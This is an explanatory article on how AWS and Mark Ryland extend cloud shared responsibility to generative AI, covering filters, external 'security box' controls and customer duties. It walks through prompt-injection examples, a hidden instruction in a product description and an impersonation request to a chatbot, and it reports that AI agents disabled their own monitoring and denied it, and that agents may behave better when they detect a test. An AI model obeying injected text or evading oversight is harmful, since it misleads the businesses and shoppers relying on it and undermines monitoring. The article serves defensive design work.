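# Mark Ryland on extending the cloud shared-responsibility model to generative AI

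## Ryland's role and the cloud model he starts from

A company that rents computing from a cloud provider shares the work of securing its systems with that provider. Under what the industry calls the shared-responsibility model, each side secures what it controls. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, explains its services to customers in these terms. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, complicates this division because the AI model inside an application often comes from a third company. Mark Ryland, for years a director of security at AWS, has argued that responsibility for such systems extends beyond the cloud provider and its customer.

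Ryland worked at Microsoft for 13 years in two stints and joined AWS in 2011, where he built the team of technical advisers for public-sector customers. According to his biography on the security podcast KBKAST (*From AWS re:Invent 2025*, 2025), he then founded AWS's Office of the CISO (chief information security officer) and ran it from 2018 to 2023. In a 2019 AWS profile, he said that customers who asked to speak to the security chief would probably meet the office's staff. He stayed on as a director in AWS Security, working mostly with regulators and public-sector customers on cloud and AI security. He also represented Amazon on the governing board of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the security of freely shared software, and in two industry groups on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI. He has since left AWS. Istari Digital announced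 on 26 May 2026 that he had become its vice president of AI (*Former AWS Chief Solutions Architect for the Worldwide Public Sector to Lead*, 2026), and OpenSSF's board page now lists Matt Wilson for AWS. Ryland made all the statements discussed here while working for AWS, which sells the services they concern.

### The rule in the cloud

AWS says it is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the hardware, software, networking and buildings that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it puts there. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* explains that the customer's share depends on the service it uses.

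A retailer that keeps its orders in a database, for example, can rent a virtual machine from AWS's EC2 service and install the database software itself. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, and one physical machine can run many of them. AWS is responsible for the physical machine, the system that hosts the virtual machines and everything below that, including the security of the building. The retailer is responsible for the operating system inside its virtual machine (the "guest" system), the database software and the firewall settings. If an attacker gets in through a known flaw that the retailer left unpatched in the database, the retailer is responsible, even though the machine is in Amazon's building.

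The retailer can also buy the same database as a managed service, Amazon RDS. AWS then runs the operating system and the database software, but shares the patching with the customer. According to *Shared responsibility*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, AWS finds the vulnerabilities, develops and tests the patches, releases them within a promised time and notifies its customers. The customer reviews the updates and then picks a maintenance window, applies the update or schedules a restart before the deadline AWS gives. A retailer that ignores the notices can still end up running flawed software, and is partly to blame if it does. With DynamoDB, a different kind of database in which many customers share the same underlying systems, AWS applies the patches without any action by the customer.

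| Duty | Database on a rented virtual machine (EC2) | Managed database (RDS) | Managed database on shared systems (DynamoDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Retailer runs the guest system | AWS | AWS |
| Patching the database | Retailer | AWS prepares and releases; retailer schedules or applies | AWS |
| Access rights | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Data, including its classification and encryption options | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |

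The top two rows move from left to right, but the bottom two don't, because the retailer still decides who may read the orders and how sensitive they are, however much of the system it hands over. Careless permissions can expose data in a managed database as easily as in one the retailer runs itself.

AWS also sorts individual security measures, or "controls", by who carries them out. The customer inherits some entirely from AWS, such as the physical protection of data centres. Others belong to the customer alone, such as keeping certain data within a particular secure zone. AWS calls the rest shared, but this usually means that each party does the same kind of work separately. In staff training, for instance, AWS trains its employees and the customer trains its own. RDS patching is a rarer arrangement, in which one side's work is useless until the other side does its part.

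Ryland's account of the cloud, which predates commercial generative AI, closely follows this division. In the 2019 profile he told AWS that security gets much easier when a customer doesn't have to run everything "from the concrete floor up to the application", but that the customer's remaining responsibility is "still significant". The same month, in SiliconANGLE's *Can cloud providers keep sky from falling on cybersecurity?* (2019), an AWS-sponsored interview segment, he said security staff would apply their freed-up expertise to protecting applications. The customer's work therefore moves up the stack, towards the software that only the customer understands.

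In November 2023, AWS also urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to say more about the model in its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide to managing security risk. NIST's draft mentioned shared-responsibility models in a single bullet point. In its *Response to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Draft and Implementation Examples*, AWS asked for a full paragraph, arguing that many organisations using the framework might not know the term. It proposed wording in which a customer delegates some controls to the cloud provider and then oversees the provider instead of operating those controls itself. The response is a company submission and does not bear Ryland's name.

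A second request in the same document shows a weakness in the shared-responsibility model. NIST's draft said that organisations should monitor the activities of their outside providers. AWS asked to replace "monitor" with "maintain awareness of", arguing that full visibility into a provider's systems could raise the security risk and might be technically impossible. As a cloud provider, AWS has an obvious interest in that wording, but its argument is fair, since thousands of customers who could see into the same data centre would put one another at risk. Customers therefore have to rely largely on trust that the provider is meeting its responsibilities, with compliance documents as their evidence. They need more of that trust when the provider is also responsible for a generative AI model whose training they never saw.

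### What a generative AI application adds

Suppose the retailer now adds an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about their orders. The assistant is built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The model provider is the company that trained the model and licenses its use. It may or may not also be the cloud provider. AWS, for example, hosts Anthropic's Claude but has also trained its own models, called Titan. The training data are the text and other material the model learned from. The model weights are the numbers that training produced. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies them and knows the model's design has in effect copied the model.

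The retailer has two common ways to fit the model to its business. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as old conversations with the retailer's support staff. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds information without changing the weights. The application fetches documents at the time of a request and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives.

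With RAG, when a shopper asks whether a lamp can be returned to the shop, the application looks up the order in the database, along with the returns policy and the product page. It combines these with the shopper's question and the retailer's standing instructions into one prompt. The model produces an output, which the application processes before showing it to the shopper.

The cloud model doesn't list model weights, training data or prompts. AWS's published chart makes the customer responsible for its data, applications, firewall settings and encryption, and AWS responsible for computing, storage and networking. Model weights don't fit well in either column because they run on the cloud provider's machines, belong to the model provider and affect the answers shoppers get from the retailer's application. The model provider chose the training data before the retailer signed any contract.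 A prompt contains text from the retailer, the shopper and whoever wrote the documents that the application fetched.

Under the existing cloud model, prompts and retrieved documents could count as customer data, and outputs as part of the application. This works fairly well for storage and confidentiality, since a saved prompt needs encryption and access rights like any other record.

The cloud rule works badly for prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. For example, an outside seller on the retailer's site might end the description of the lamp with a sentence telling the assistant to promise every buyer a full refund. The application fetches the description as it should, and the model follows the sentence, promising the shopper a refund that the retailer never meant to offer. Yet every party can show that it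 fulfilled its duties in the table. The operating system was up to date, the database gave the right record to an application with permission to read it, and nobody stole any data.

Three companies could have reduced the risk. The model provider could have trained the model to resist such sentences better. The retailer could have put a guardrail (a filter or check on a model's input or output) between the product pages and the prompt, or a second one between the output and the shopper. The cloud provider could have offered the filter ready-made. The cloud rule assigns duties by control, and each of these companies controls part of the path the sentence took.

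AWS has acknowledged the model provider as an additional party in material it published without Ryland. Its *Securing generative AI* advises users to find out how the information they enter is handled by the model provider and by the provider of the environment where the model runs, which makes three parties including the user. An AWS e-book on generative AI security starts with the older two-party division, telling customers to separate their own duties from their cloud provider's. The two pieces of advice are compatible, but the e-book leaves the model provider for later.

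### What Ryland has said about AI

Ryland's public record on AI security is short, and in it he never names cloud provider, model provider and customer as the three parties to a division of duties. He comes closest in the earliest item, a set of slides for a NIST online workshop on 17 January 2024. An executive order had told NIST to extend its Secure Software Development Framework, a guide to building software safely, to generative AI. According to its invitation, NIST held the workshop to collect views on this from industry, universities and government. Akin's *NIST Hosts Workshop on Secure AI Software Development* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM among the other participants, and reports that speakers repeatedly discussed what AI security has in common with existing cloud practice. In one line of his slides, *Secure Development of GenAI Systems* (2024),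 Ryland spread responsibility across six roles, from the owners of data to the providers of infrastructure. One firm may fill several of these roles. The retailer with its assistant, for example, could own data, design the retrieval and develop the application.

In June 2025, Ryland and his colleague Jason Garman were scheduled to lead a session on managing the risks of generative AI at re:Inforce, AWS's security conference in Philadelphia. It was planned as a chalk talk, AWS's term for an hour-long discussion with a small audience. According to the abstract in AWS's *Elevate your AI security* (2025), the session would present a framework for breaking down safety and security risks. It would also offer advice on protecting company data through "zero trust", the practice of checking every request wherever it comes from, and on using Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filtering product. The abstract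 does not address which party is responsible for what.

It also doesn't come up in the podcast that KBKAST recorded at AWS's re:Invent conference in Las Vegas and released on 17 December 2025. Ryland discussed regulators and the pace of AI adoption. He thought the share of companies making advanced use of agents, systems in which a model plans and carries out actions through software tools, was probably still low and would take a few years to become high. He expected adoption to follow the course of the cloud, which customers distrusted at first and later considered often more secure than their own machines. He also recommended treating many technology choices as "two-way doors", decisions that a company can reverse after a couple of months if they turn out badly. That advice is sensible for picking a vendor but less useful for security, because cancelling a service does not undo a data leak.

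The more useful part of the interview covers how Ryland dealt with governments. US officials were interested in memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a common class of bugs. In response to their request for information, AWS said that even Rust, a memory-safe language, has an unsafe mode that programmers sometimes need. It urged them to consider mathematical proofs of a program's correctness as well. Ryland says the resulting policy paper included both ideas, though KBKAST offers no other account. His approach was to ask what concern lay behind a requirement and then propose a broader way to address it. The workshop slides take a somewhat similar approach, extending an existing NIST framework to cover data and models.

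Two blog posts followed in 2026. Ryland alone signed one of them, which announced AWS's part in a $12.5 million fund to help open source projects cope with a flood of AI-generated bug reports. He writes that responsibility "cannot and should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers", the people, often volunteers, who look after the code. The sharing he describes is between large technology companies and those maintainers, and does not involve cloud customers.

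The other post, AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, deals more directly with AI applications. It summarises the company's answer to a January 2026 NIST request for information, and mainly proposes a "security box" of fixed controls outside the agent. Ryland wrote it with Riggs Goodman III and Todd MacDermid, so its arguments can't be attributed to him alone. AWS published it on 2 April 2026. The post advises "organizations" in general and doesn't specify which of the companies behind an agent should build the box and which should maintain it.

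## Ryland's argument that each layer must protect itself

On his slides for the January 2024 NIST workshop, Ryland divided responsibility more finely than the split between cloud provider, model provider and customer. He listed data owners, model owners, fine-tuners, RAG designers and application developers, and added the providers of machine-learning infrastructure in brackets. He didn't say which companies usually fill these roles. For the retailer's assistant, the most natural reading is this:

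| Role on the slide | Likely party | What that party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Model provider and customer | The training data; the retailer's orders, policies and product pages |
| Model owner | Model provider | The foundation model's weights |
| Fine-tuner | Customer | The old support conversations used for further training |
| RAG designer | Customer | Which documents the application fetches |
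| Application developer | Customer | The standing instructions and the handling of outputs |
| Infrastructure provider | Cloud provider | The machines that run the model and the application |

The customer appears in four of the six rows. At a large retailer, a different team might do each of those jobs, and the team that picks product pages for retrieval could let in a seller's hidden instruction without the application's developers knowing. The cloud model treats the customer as one party, so it doesn't address this problem between teams.

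### Where the filters go

One slide traces a request through an application in five steps:

1. The application receives the user's input, and may fetch data from other sources.
2. It combines the input and the fetched data into a prompt.
3. A model, either pre-trained or fine-tuned, completes the prompt.
4. The application processes the completion, which is the model's raw output.
5. The application sends the response to the user.

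Next to the diagram, Ryland wrote that each layer is responsible for "appropriate guardrails/filters" on inputs 1, 3 and A and on outputs B, 4 and 5. A seems to mark the data going into training and fine-tuning. He didn't explain B.

In the retailer's case, the filter at step 1 checks the shopper's question, perhaps for a card number that the model doesn't need. At A, the model provider screens its training data, and the retailer strips names from the support conversations before fine-tuning. At step 4 the retailer can look for a refund offer that its policy doesn't allow, and at step 5 it can check the finished reply.

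The seller's sentence in the lamp description gets past the first filter because the product page is added to the request only after the shopper's question has come in. The first checkpoint on Ryland's list that it reaches is step 3, where the prompt passes from the retailer's application to the model provider's model, and each company could assume that the other is checking it. A March 2024 AWS blog post, which Ryland didn't write, describes the same flow and partly addresses this problem. It explains that a model provider's own filters are part of the model, and that the company using the model usually can't change them but can add its own. The post also recommends a control at step 2, which Ryland's list omits. If a customer's record contains an internal fraud score, the application should remove the score before building the prompt so that the model can't reveal it.

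### From costly models to guarded layers

Ryland's slides are bullet points, so the argument given here is partly a reconstruction, but he stated two of its premises himself. He told the workshop that the security and safety of the foundation model are "only part of the story", and called for an approach that covers the whole system. He also said that large models are hard to modify and "too expensive to rebuild frequently".

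The second premise is about how models differ from ordinary software. When a database has a flaw, a developer changes the faulty code and releases a patch. A model obeys the seller's sentence because of its weights, not any single line of code, so the model provider has to train it further and then check that nothing else got worse. AWS gave a smaller example of the same difficulty. A customer who wants to delete one person's record from a fine-tuned model must remove it from the data and repeat the fine-tuning.

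Ryland concluded that because models are expensive to rebuild, companies need filters at each layer and a way to roll back updates that expose flaws. They also need "disgorgement", methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. They should then use what they learn in the next round of model building. Until the model itself improves, companies therefore rely on the controls around it. A retailer, however, can roll back to an earlier version of a model only while someone still offers it.

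An earlier slide covers separation of duties, which means splitting sensitive work so that no one person controls all of it. Ryland's example was that model weights are sensitive data that people don't need to access directly. He didn't derive the principle from the cost of retraining, and treating it as another way to contain flaws is a modest inference.

The last step, that whoever runs a layer must guard it, takes more inference. Ryland assigned the filters to "each layer", and only his list of roles suggests that he meant the people or companies in charge of it. The argument also has a gap, because even if flaws have to be caught outside the model, one good filter in the application might be enough. Two premises that Ryland didn't state would close the gap. One is the cloud rule that each party is responsible for what it controls. The other is that each party knows things the others don't.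 The model provider, for example, has never read the retailer's returns policy, and the retailer can't inspect the training data. These premises make it fairly convincing that every party has some filtering to do, but they don't settle who bears the loss when all of them miss the same sentence.

### The security box

The workshop contributed to NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). By January 2026, NIST was asking about agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Ryland and his two co-authors took the four principles in their April post from Amazon's reply to that request.

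Their first principle extends secure development practices to the AI parts of a system. Because a model's answers vary, AWS wants organisations to add simulated attacks and continuous monitoring to ordinary software tests, and to test again whenever the model, the prompts or the tools change. The second principle keeps traditional security controls in place, above all least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. These two principles carry over existing practice, while the three authors present the other two as new.

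The third principle is the security box, whose rules determine which tools the agent can use, what it can do with them and what data it can reach. The stated reason for keeping these rules outside the agent is that language models are "probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms". A prompt can instruct the model to respect a limit, but a prompt injection can override that instruction.

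Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, had described the idea in *Agent Safety is a Box*, posted on his personal blog on 12 January, so it was circulating at AWS before Ryland signed it. In Brooker's version, the agent runs in an isolated environment with a single exit, called the gateway. Network controls block every other route, and the gateway checks each request to use a tool. His example, which fits the retailer well, is that a refund can't exceed the original price and each order can have only one refund.

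Suppose the retailer turns its assistant into an agent that can issue refunds, and the seller's sentence now tells it to refund everyone. The agent requests $400 for a $40 lamp. The gateway compares the amount with the order and refuses, whatever the prompt contained. It would allow a request for $40. If 1,000 shoppers each bought one lamp, the retailer could still lose up to $40,000, but it can calculate that maximum in advance.

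The box does less to address the original problem, in which the assistant only promised a refund. Brooker points out that his box concerns what agents do more than what they say, and promising a refund in a chat does not transfer any money. For text, AWS offers Bedrock Guardrails, which uses small AI models to inspect prompts and responses and so can also make errors. AWS also sells checks that compare an answer with a formal model of a subject. These could catch the false promise if the retailer had first written its returns policy as a formal model.

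In his 2024 slides, Ryland relied mainly on filters because models were costly to change, while the 2026 post puts fixed external rules first because models are unpredictable. The post also warns that model updates can alter an agent's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models rarely change. The newer reason is better because cheap retraining would weaken only the 2024 argument, since an injection could still manipulate a model that was retrained every week.

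### Autonomy and records

Under the fourth principle, an agent starts by recommending high-consequence actions, such as financial transactions, for a person to approve. The organisation records the recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome. If the record stays good, the organisation can replace prior approval with later review, and eventually let the agent act alone. Ryland and his co-authors want organisations to do this for one type of operation at a time, so a good record on small refunds would not allow the retailer's agent to change delivery addresses on its own. Organisations can also withdraw autonomy, and some limits remain however well the agent performs.

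The post doesn't specify how good a record must be, and even a record with no mistakes can be misleading. If reviewers check 300 refunds and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a retailer that handles 2,000 refunds a day, that would be up to about 20 mistakes daily. The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but an attacker has good reason to send requests that don't.

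The record must also be safe from the agent. The three authors compare agents to employees, whom no organisation would let edit their own audit logs. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it.

### What AWS supplies and what the customer keeps

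The post names the AWS product behind each part of the design. Most belong to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. A rough division of duties follows from what those products do:

| Part of the design | AWS supplies | The customer still has to |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A small virtual machine around the agent | Secure the code it runs there |
| Identity | Machine identities and credential storage | Decide what each agent may do |
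| Tool access | A gateway and a language for writing rules | Choose the tools, then write and review the rules |
| Records | Traces of the agent's activity | Read them and investigate |
| Running the model | A closed environment for prompts and responses | Turn on logging, manage the keys and retest after updates |

This closely resembles the managed database, where AWS runs the infrastructure and the retailer decides who gets access. The customer's decisions are harder here, though, because a rule for an agent has to anticipate what the agent might try to do, while a database permission covers one known set of records. AWS lets customers draft rules in ordinary English and uses software to turn them into formal policy, but someone at the retailer still has to check that the draft includes the limit of one refund per order.

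Ryland and his co-authors say little about the model provider. They tell "organizations" to test again after a model update, but don't ask the provider to announce the update or explain what changed. They also note that on Bedrock neither AWS nor the model provider accesses customers' prompts and responses. This protects confidentiality, but it also keeps the model provider from watching for attacks on the retailer's agent, so the retailer has to do more of the detection.

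### Support for external controls

According to Constellation Research's *AWS re:Inforce 2025*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon, said at AWS's conference in June 2025 that the vast majority of reported problems with language models "are just traditional security problems with LLM products". If he is right, most failures start outside the model, as Ryland's first premise implies. However, Brandwine gave no count, and people tend to report the kinds of flaws they already know how to find. At the same event, his colleague Karen Haberkorn said that agents are more creative than conventional services, which can do only what their code allows.

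*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a survey for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reports more than 80 substantive comments filed with NIST. The most common position, which Amazon shared, was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new one. The AI search company Perplexity, the security firm CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Two policy groups cited attacks in which attackers adapted to defences against injection and jailbreaks and got past them more than 90% of the time. That figure is the best support for the post's third principle, because it bears directly on whether a model can enforce its own limits.

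The agreement has limits. The Frontier Model Forum, where Ryland had represented Amazon, also backed fixed controls, but its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) called for combining them with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". Perplexity argued in its filing, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), that many existing security mechanisms suit agents poorly because they were designed for predictable software. BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that agents' unpredictability makes rule-based controls difficult, Cybersecurity Dive reported. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), found wide agreement that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting. The post's claim that traditional controls remain "fully applicable" is a little stronger than that finding.

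### Harm within the rules

An agent can do damage without breaking any rule. In *NIST RFI Response*, a filing for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, Mallah (2026) warned that an agent could gradually collect data and credentials through steps that are each permitted. For example, the retailer's agent may need to look up any shopper's order, and it could assemble the whole customer list by looking up one order after another.

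The post recommends granting fewer permissions and keeping people in charge of high-consequence actions. Goodman, a co-author, went further in another AWS post on 14 April, telling organisations to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. This is sound advice and reduces the possible damage, but some permissions are dangerous only in combination. A cap on lookups per hour would help with the customer list. Brooker concedes that most current authorisation systems can't express some of the limits he would like, and tend not to work across several tools.

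Mallah's other warning, that agents can cause harm together even when each follows its rules, is harder for Ryland's approach to address. His example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where he says agents created malware and hired people outside normal channels, although no designer had intended it. A simpler case would be two rival retailers' pricing agents, each told to undercut the other by a cent. If both obey, both retailers end up selling at a loss. A price floor would prevent this, but someone has to foresee the need for one. If each party guards only its own layer, nobody is responsible for watching what happens between them. The post calls for isolation that prevents data leaking between agents, but doesn't directly answer this objection.

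Mallah nonetheless agrees that fixed external controls should come first, because a control that doesn't reason can't be deceived. Ryland and his co-authors expect that specialised AI agents might eventually replace some of the fixed rules, but Mallah would accept AI monitors only as a supplement, since a capable agent might fool a monitor as it might fool a person. On present evidence Mallah's position is safer, and Ryland and his co-authors would themselves allow the replacement only after experience and evaluation.

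The post acknowledges a weakness in human approval. Reviewing 2,000 refunds a day at one minute each would take more than 33 hours, and tired reviewers would soon approve everything. The three authors warn that this shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail". They would reserve approval for decisions with serious consequences, which is sensible but incomplete. Mallah adds that people lose the skill to step in once agents do the work, and that an agent might behave better when it detects a test. The post provides for bringing back human oversight, but this assumes that the retailer still employs someone who can judge a refund.

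AWS sells the controls it recommends. The post presents the company's products as evidence of practical experience but doesn't discuss this conflict of interest. Constellation Research describes security at AWS as more a feature of its services than a business of its own, but a customer who adopts the box through AgentCore is still buying from AWS. Mallah also supports the idea, and his institute sells no such product, which makes it less likely that the idea is only a sales pitch. Two important components, the software that isolates agents and the language for writing rules, are open source, so a customer could build much of the box elsewhere.

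The commercial risk would grow if NIST adopted one company's design. Wallsten and Oh Lam think the market is now too fragmented for any single firm to dictate the framework. They also note that voluntary NIST standards tend to become requirements in practice, through negligence lawsuits, government purchasing and insurance. Firms whose products already matched the standard would then have an advantage, and smaller competitors would have to pay to catch up.

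## How duties shift from ready-made applications to self-trained models

In his January 2024 slides, Ryland showed an AWS chart, the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, before presenting the six roles. The matrix, which Ryland did not create, sorts AI systems by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. AWS introduced it in a blog post on 19 October 2023 and lists Matt Saner as an author of that post. Two later AWS posts apply the matrix in detail, one on data and compliance by Mark Keating and Samuel Waymouth, and one on security controls by Maitreya Ranganath and Dutch Schwartz.

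### The five scopes

AWS numbers the scopes from 1, where the customer owns least, to 5, where it owns most. The retailer could run its customer support at any of them:

1. **Consumer application.** Staff use a public service on the terms that any consumer accepts. A support worker pastes a shopper's complaint into ChatGPT and asks for a draft reply.
2. **Enterprise application.** The retailer signs a contract for software with generative AI built in, such as a customer-service program that drafts replies.
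3. **Pre-trained model.** The retailer builds its own assistant on another company's model and adds its orders and returns policy through RAG. This is the assistant described so far, and AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* gives a very similar chatbot as its example.
4. **Fine-tuned model.** The retailer trains that model further on its old support conversations.
5. **Self-trained model.** The retailer trains a model from scratch on data it owns or acquires. AWS expects few organisations to do this because of the cost.

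Scopes 1 and 2 differ in their contracts, but AWS draws the same data-flow diagram for both. A worker who pays for a personal ChatGPT subscription is still in scope 1. At scope 2, the retailer can ask whether the vendor trains models on its data. It should ask, because Keating and Waymouth warn that most such vendors want to train on customer data and that a customer probably consents by default. A retailer can also enter scope 2 without buying anything, when an update adds AI features to software it already has.

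A higher scope number means more duties for the customer but not necessarily more risk. Scope 1 gives the retailer the least work and the least protection, so AWS advises treating everything staff type there as public. The retailer can block the site on its own network, but a worker can still reach it from home, which is why Keating and Waymouth think outright bans can backfire.

At every scope, AWS tells customers to review five security disciplines. These are governance and compliance (policies and reporting), legal and privacy (contracts and the law), risk management (identifying threats), controls (measures against those threats), and resilience (keeping the service available). The disciplines organize the review but don't assign work to anyone.

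The best source for how duties are assigned is Ranganath and Schwartz, who colour each part of the system by whether the customer or "the provider" controls it. They use one colour for the provider, although at scope 3 one company may have trained the model and another may host it. The table below splits the provider into application vendor, model provider and cloud provider, and this split is an inference everywhere in the table. Otherwise, the cells follow AWS's texts unless marked.

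| Duty | 1. Consumer application | 2. Enterprise application | 3. Pre-trained model | 4. Fine-tuned model | 5. Self-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Vendor (inferred) | Vendor (inferred) | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, and retailer on rented machines (inferred) |
| Model weights | Vendor | Vendor | Model provider | Retailer, for the fine-tuned version | Retailer |
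| Training data | Vendor | Vendor | Model provider | Model provider; retailer for fine-tuning data | Retailer |
| Prompts and retrieved data | Retailer, for what staff enter | Retailer, for what staff enter | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| User access | Retailer, by allowing or blocking the site | Vendor builds the roles; retailer assigns them | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Output filtering | Vendor | Vendor | Model provider's built-in filters, plus retailer's own | Model provider's built-in filters, plus retailer's own | Retailer |

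The retailer's work grows most between scopes 2 and 3, when it becomes the application's developer. The model provider's fixed filters still limit its control in scope 3. Ranganath and Schwartz give the example of a health application that needs anatomical words the model filters out. They advise its developer to consider scope 4 or 5, where the developer would take on many more duties to change that one setting.

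### Using a hosted model

A retailer at scope 3 has two sets of terms to check, the hosting service's and the model provider's. For example, one of the Anthropic models on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, has its own licence terms, and its charges appear on the AWS bill under the model provider's name, according to the AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5*.

AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each provider's Bedrock models in a separate account that the provider can't enter. In their April 2026 post, Ryland and his co-authors could therefore write that neither AWS nor the model provider accesses customers' prompts and responses.

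Two months later, that was no longer true of every model. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review to detect misuse. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

AWS has since changed the arrangement, and its *Data retention* now states that Anthropic doesn't receive the data. For Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, AWS itself keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them. If the retailer has set its account to retain nothing, Bedrock blocks its requests to these models. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that people review only traffic that automated classifiers have flagged. It also lists a smaller exception for most OpenAI models, whose flagged traffic AWS keeps for automated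 checks. Some customers are exempt until the end of 2026 under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme AWS built with Anthropic (AWS, 2026). The April claim therefore still holds for model providers, but whether it holds for AWS now depends on the model.

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, used the June launch to criticise the shared-responsibility model itself. He accepted that customers should be responsible for their own retention setting, but objected that AWS had introduced it without warning, so anyone with the right key could change it for a whole account before the security team had heard of it. AWS published the rule for blocking such changes only after the launch. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) adds that the changes appeared in a different log from other Bedrock activity, where existing alarms would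 miss them. The complaint about sharing data with Anthropic is now out of date, but the one about notice still holds because customers can't carry out a duty they don't know about.

Even when nobody else sees the prompts, the retailer has to decide what goes into them. A foundation model can't restrict which data each user sees, as a database can, and may repeat anything in its prompt to whoever is asking. Ranganath and Schwartz therefore advise customers to assume that prompt injection can succeed and that the user can read the whole prompt.

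In their example, shopper X tells a support chatbot to pretend he is shopper Y and list Y's last ten orders. The model might comply, but the application sends X's verified identity with every request to the order system, which returns only X's orders, so the model has none of Y's orders to reveal. The same design would make it much harder for the retailer's agent to build a customer list one order at a time.

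### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning puts the retailer's own data into the model's weights, where nobody can set permissions on it. Ranganath and Schwartz imagine a model trained on websites about skydiving and scuba diving. If a user asks for the best places to dive near Los Angeles, the model may draw on both subjects, and no setting can confine it to one. A prompt can steer the model, but Ranganath and Schwartz warn against relying on prompts for security.

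AWS would classify the whole model by the most sensitive data it was trained on, and let only people with access to that class of data use it. This rule is severe for a public assistant. If 20 of the retailer's 100,000 old conversations discuss fraud investigations, the whole model becomes confidential and no shopper may use it. The retailer has to either remove those 20 conversations before training or restrict the model to authorised staff.

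Deletion is just as awkward, because European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, and each erasure would mean repeating the fine-tuning. AWS therefore recommends leaving personal details and anything that changes often out of the fine-tuning data, and fetching them through RAG instead. The retailer can then delete a shopper's address from its database without retraining the model.

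The retailer controls the fine-tuned model, but if it uses Bedrock, the model is kept in storage that AWS controls. The retailer can encrypt its model with its own key, and an employee then needs permission to use both the model and the key.

### Who owns the model and who runs the software

The scopes are based on who owns the AI model, while the cloud shared-responsibility model is based on who runs the software, as in the earlier choice between running a database on a rented machine and using a managed database. A retailer can be at the top of one scale and the bottom of the other, but the two are easy to confuse because the customer's work increases along both.

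AWS's *Generative AI*, a guidance page, touches on the second scale when it notes that the provider of a managed service takes more responsibility than it would if the customer built its own. Applying the cloud rule to both scales gives four combinations, partly by inference:

| | On a managed AWS service | On virtual machines the retailer rents |
|---|---|---|
| **Another company's model** | AWS runs the model; the retailer secures its application | The retailer also patches the guest system and checks the downloaded weights |
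| **The retailer's own model** | AWS maintains the training systems; the retailer is responsible for the data and the model | The retailer is responsible for the data, the model, the guest system and the training software |

Mixing the scales makes it unclear who should check downloaded weights. A retailer that hosts a model itself must verify that the weights come from a trusted source and that nobody has altered them. For a hosted model, Ranganath and Schwartz assign this check to "your model provider", but in their closing table they tell customers to ask the "model hosting provider". With Claude on Bedrock, these are different companies. A retailer whose assistant uses Claude this way should ask AWS, which runs that copy of the model.

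In the 2026 AWS AI Security Framework, Riggs Goodman III (one of Ryland's co-authors) and Christopher Rae instead divide systems into AI that answers questions, AI that connects to company data and AI that acts. They say each kind needs all the controls of the one before it. They place these controls in three layers (infrastructure, identity and data, and the AI application) and introduce them in three phases, from prototype to large-scale use.

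Goodman and Rae also tell customers that their security architecture needn't change when they move between managed services and machines they run themselves. AWS's access rules and logs do work in both settings, but the claim is misleading about the work involved, because a retailer that leaves Bedrock for rented machines must patch their operating systems itself.

### Responsibility for unseen training data

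The shared-responsibility model assigns responsibility according to control, but at scope 3 the retailer is responsible for the output of a model that somebody else trained. On its abuse-detection page, AWS makes customers responsible for the content they generate with Bedrock and for what they and their users put in. Suppose the model learned from an unreliable web page that a lamp is safe to use in a bathroom, and the assistant repeats this to a shopper. The retailer is responsible for that answer, although it never saw the page and can't remove it from the training data.

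Keating and Waymouth suggest asking the vendor for documents that describe the model and its data, and treating their absence as a risk. They also recommend having people test the output regularly, for example once a week. These measures help, but a weekly test would find the bathroom advice only if a tester asked about bathrooms. They note that only scope 5 gives a customer full information about the training data, but few retailers could afford it.

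The retailer can still reasonably be held responsible to the shopper, since it chose the model and decided which subjects the assistant may discuss. It could, for instance, have the assistant quote safety advice only from the product page. The rule is less fair between the retailer and the model provider, because only the provider can correct the training data. AWS's sentence covers the customer's duties to AWS, while the model provider's duties to the retailer depend on the licence.

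### Amazon in several roles

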